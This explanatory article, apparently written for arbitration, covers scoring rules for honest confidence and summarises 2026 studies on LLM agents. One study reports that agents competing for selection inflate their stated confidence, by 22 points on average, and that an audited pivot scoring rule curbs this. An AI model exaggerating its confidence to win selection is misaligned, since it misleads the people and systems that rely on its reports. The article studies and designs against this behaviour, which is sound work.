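| Reported probability | Penalty if they agreed | Penalty if they did not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report is best, and this holds for any belief. If *q* is what the speaker really believes, the expected penalty is

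*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The speaker controls only *r*, and the first term on the right is zero when *r* equals *q*.

Nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing *y*, so the rule has no effect if the truth about the telephone call never comes out. An arbiter could instead score the parties on details that records can confirm, such as delivery dates, and use the results to judge how much to trust their confidence on other claims. The parties shouldn't know in advance which details the arbiter will check, or they could be careful about those and exaggerate the rest.

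### When sounding sure wins the prize

A scoring rule can also fail when reported confidence decides who wins. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the JudgeBiasBench team) prove this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* for groups of AI agents that compete to have their work selected. A small exaggeration can win an agent the whole prize, but it raises the expected penalty only by the square of the exaggeration.

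An arbiter might side with whichever party reports the higher probability of being right. In a $10,000 dispute, the contractor might be 60 per cent sure of being right while the client has reported 62 per cent. The contractor can win the money by reporting 65 per cent, which adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. To cancel that gain, the penalty would have to be $4 million per point, so a party that was completely confident and wrong would pay $4 million. If a smaller exaggeration were enough to win, the rate would have to be higher.

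Zhou and colleagues propose a rule called Audited Pivot Scoring to remove this temptation. It has four parts:

- It subtracts the benefit that an agent gets from being selected.
- It charges the agent for the value that others would have provided in its place, according to their reports.
- It gives the agent credit if its selected work proves useful.
- It adds a reward based on the Brier score.

Suppose there is one place, and agent A estimates that its document has a 60 per cent chance of being useful. Agent B has reported 70 per cent. If A exaggerates and reports 80 per cent, it takes the place, expects 0.6 in credit and is charged 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.1. Exaggerating also lowers its expected score by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, if the score has a weight of 1. A does better by reporting 60 per cent and letting B have the place.

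The platform can check a random tenth of the documents and multiply their credits and scores by ten, which leaves the expected amounts the same. But payments become much more erratic. In the two test settings, their variance was about 15 and 30 times as high as when the platform checked every document.

In the experiments, six agents competed for two places in a web-search task. When being selected brought a benefit, the models raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request. Adding an ordinary Brier score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 51.6 per cent of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to pass the selection cutoff.

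The new rule worked much better when the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. Reports differed from the models' earlier beliefs by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 32.5 under the ordinary Brier score with the same tool. This shows that models can follow good incentives when they are given the payoffs, but it doesn't show that they would calculate the payoffs on their own.

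An older, simpler rule did about as well, with an average difference of only 0.7 points. It subtracts the benefit of selection and adds a proper score, but does not charge for displacing others. That charge helps mainly when agents estimate their payoffs badly. In a simulation with errors in those estimates, it reduced the share of reports that mistakenly changed the selection from 18.6 to 11.2 per cent.

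Neither rule would suit an ordinary dispute, because both depend on cancelling the benefit of being chosen. A platform can cancel extra credit or attention that it controls, but an arbitral body can't take back the value of an award without defeating the purpose of the case.

### Sharing confidence in a group

Honest reports of confidence are easier to get from agents that share a goal. In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that these debates often do worse than a vote without discussion. In a standard mathematical model of these debates, exchanging answers does not change each agent's average chance of being right.

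An example shows why. Suppose an agent's belief works like a tally, with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. It then hears from a similar agent, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and adds one mark for whatever that agent answers. Its average chance of being right is still

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.60

Now suppose agents sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong, and a confident answer adds two marks instead of one. The average rises:

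0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.63

If the wrong answers were the confident ones, it would fall to 0.57. Sharing confidence therefore helps only if it is reasonably well calibrated.

Zhu and colleagues trained models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, using a reward based on another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. With the rating converted to a probability *r*, a right answer scores log(*r*) and a wrong one log(1 − *r*), so a wrong answer scores −1.2 at 70 per cent confidence and −4.6 at 99 per cent. Training also rewarded correct answers during the debate, which taught the models to take account of one another's ratings. The team also started debates with a more varied set of answers. These methods outperformed both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions.

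Confidence ratings were only part of the change, since the models were also trained to give correct answers. The training required questions with known answers, but the trained models can rate their confidence on new questions. An arbitral body could use a panel of such models to assess the records in a dispute, because they would all have the same goal. It would still have to check that their ratings were calibrated on disputes as well as on the training questions.
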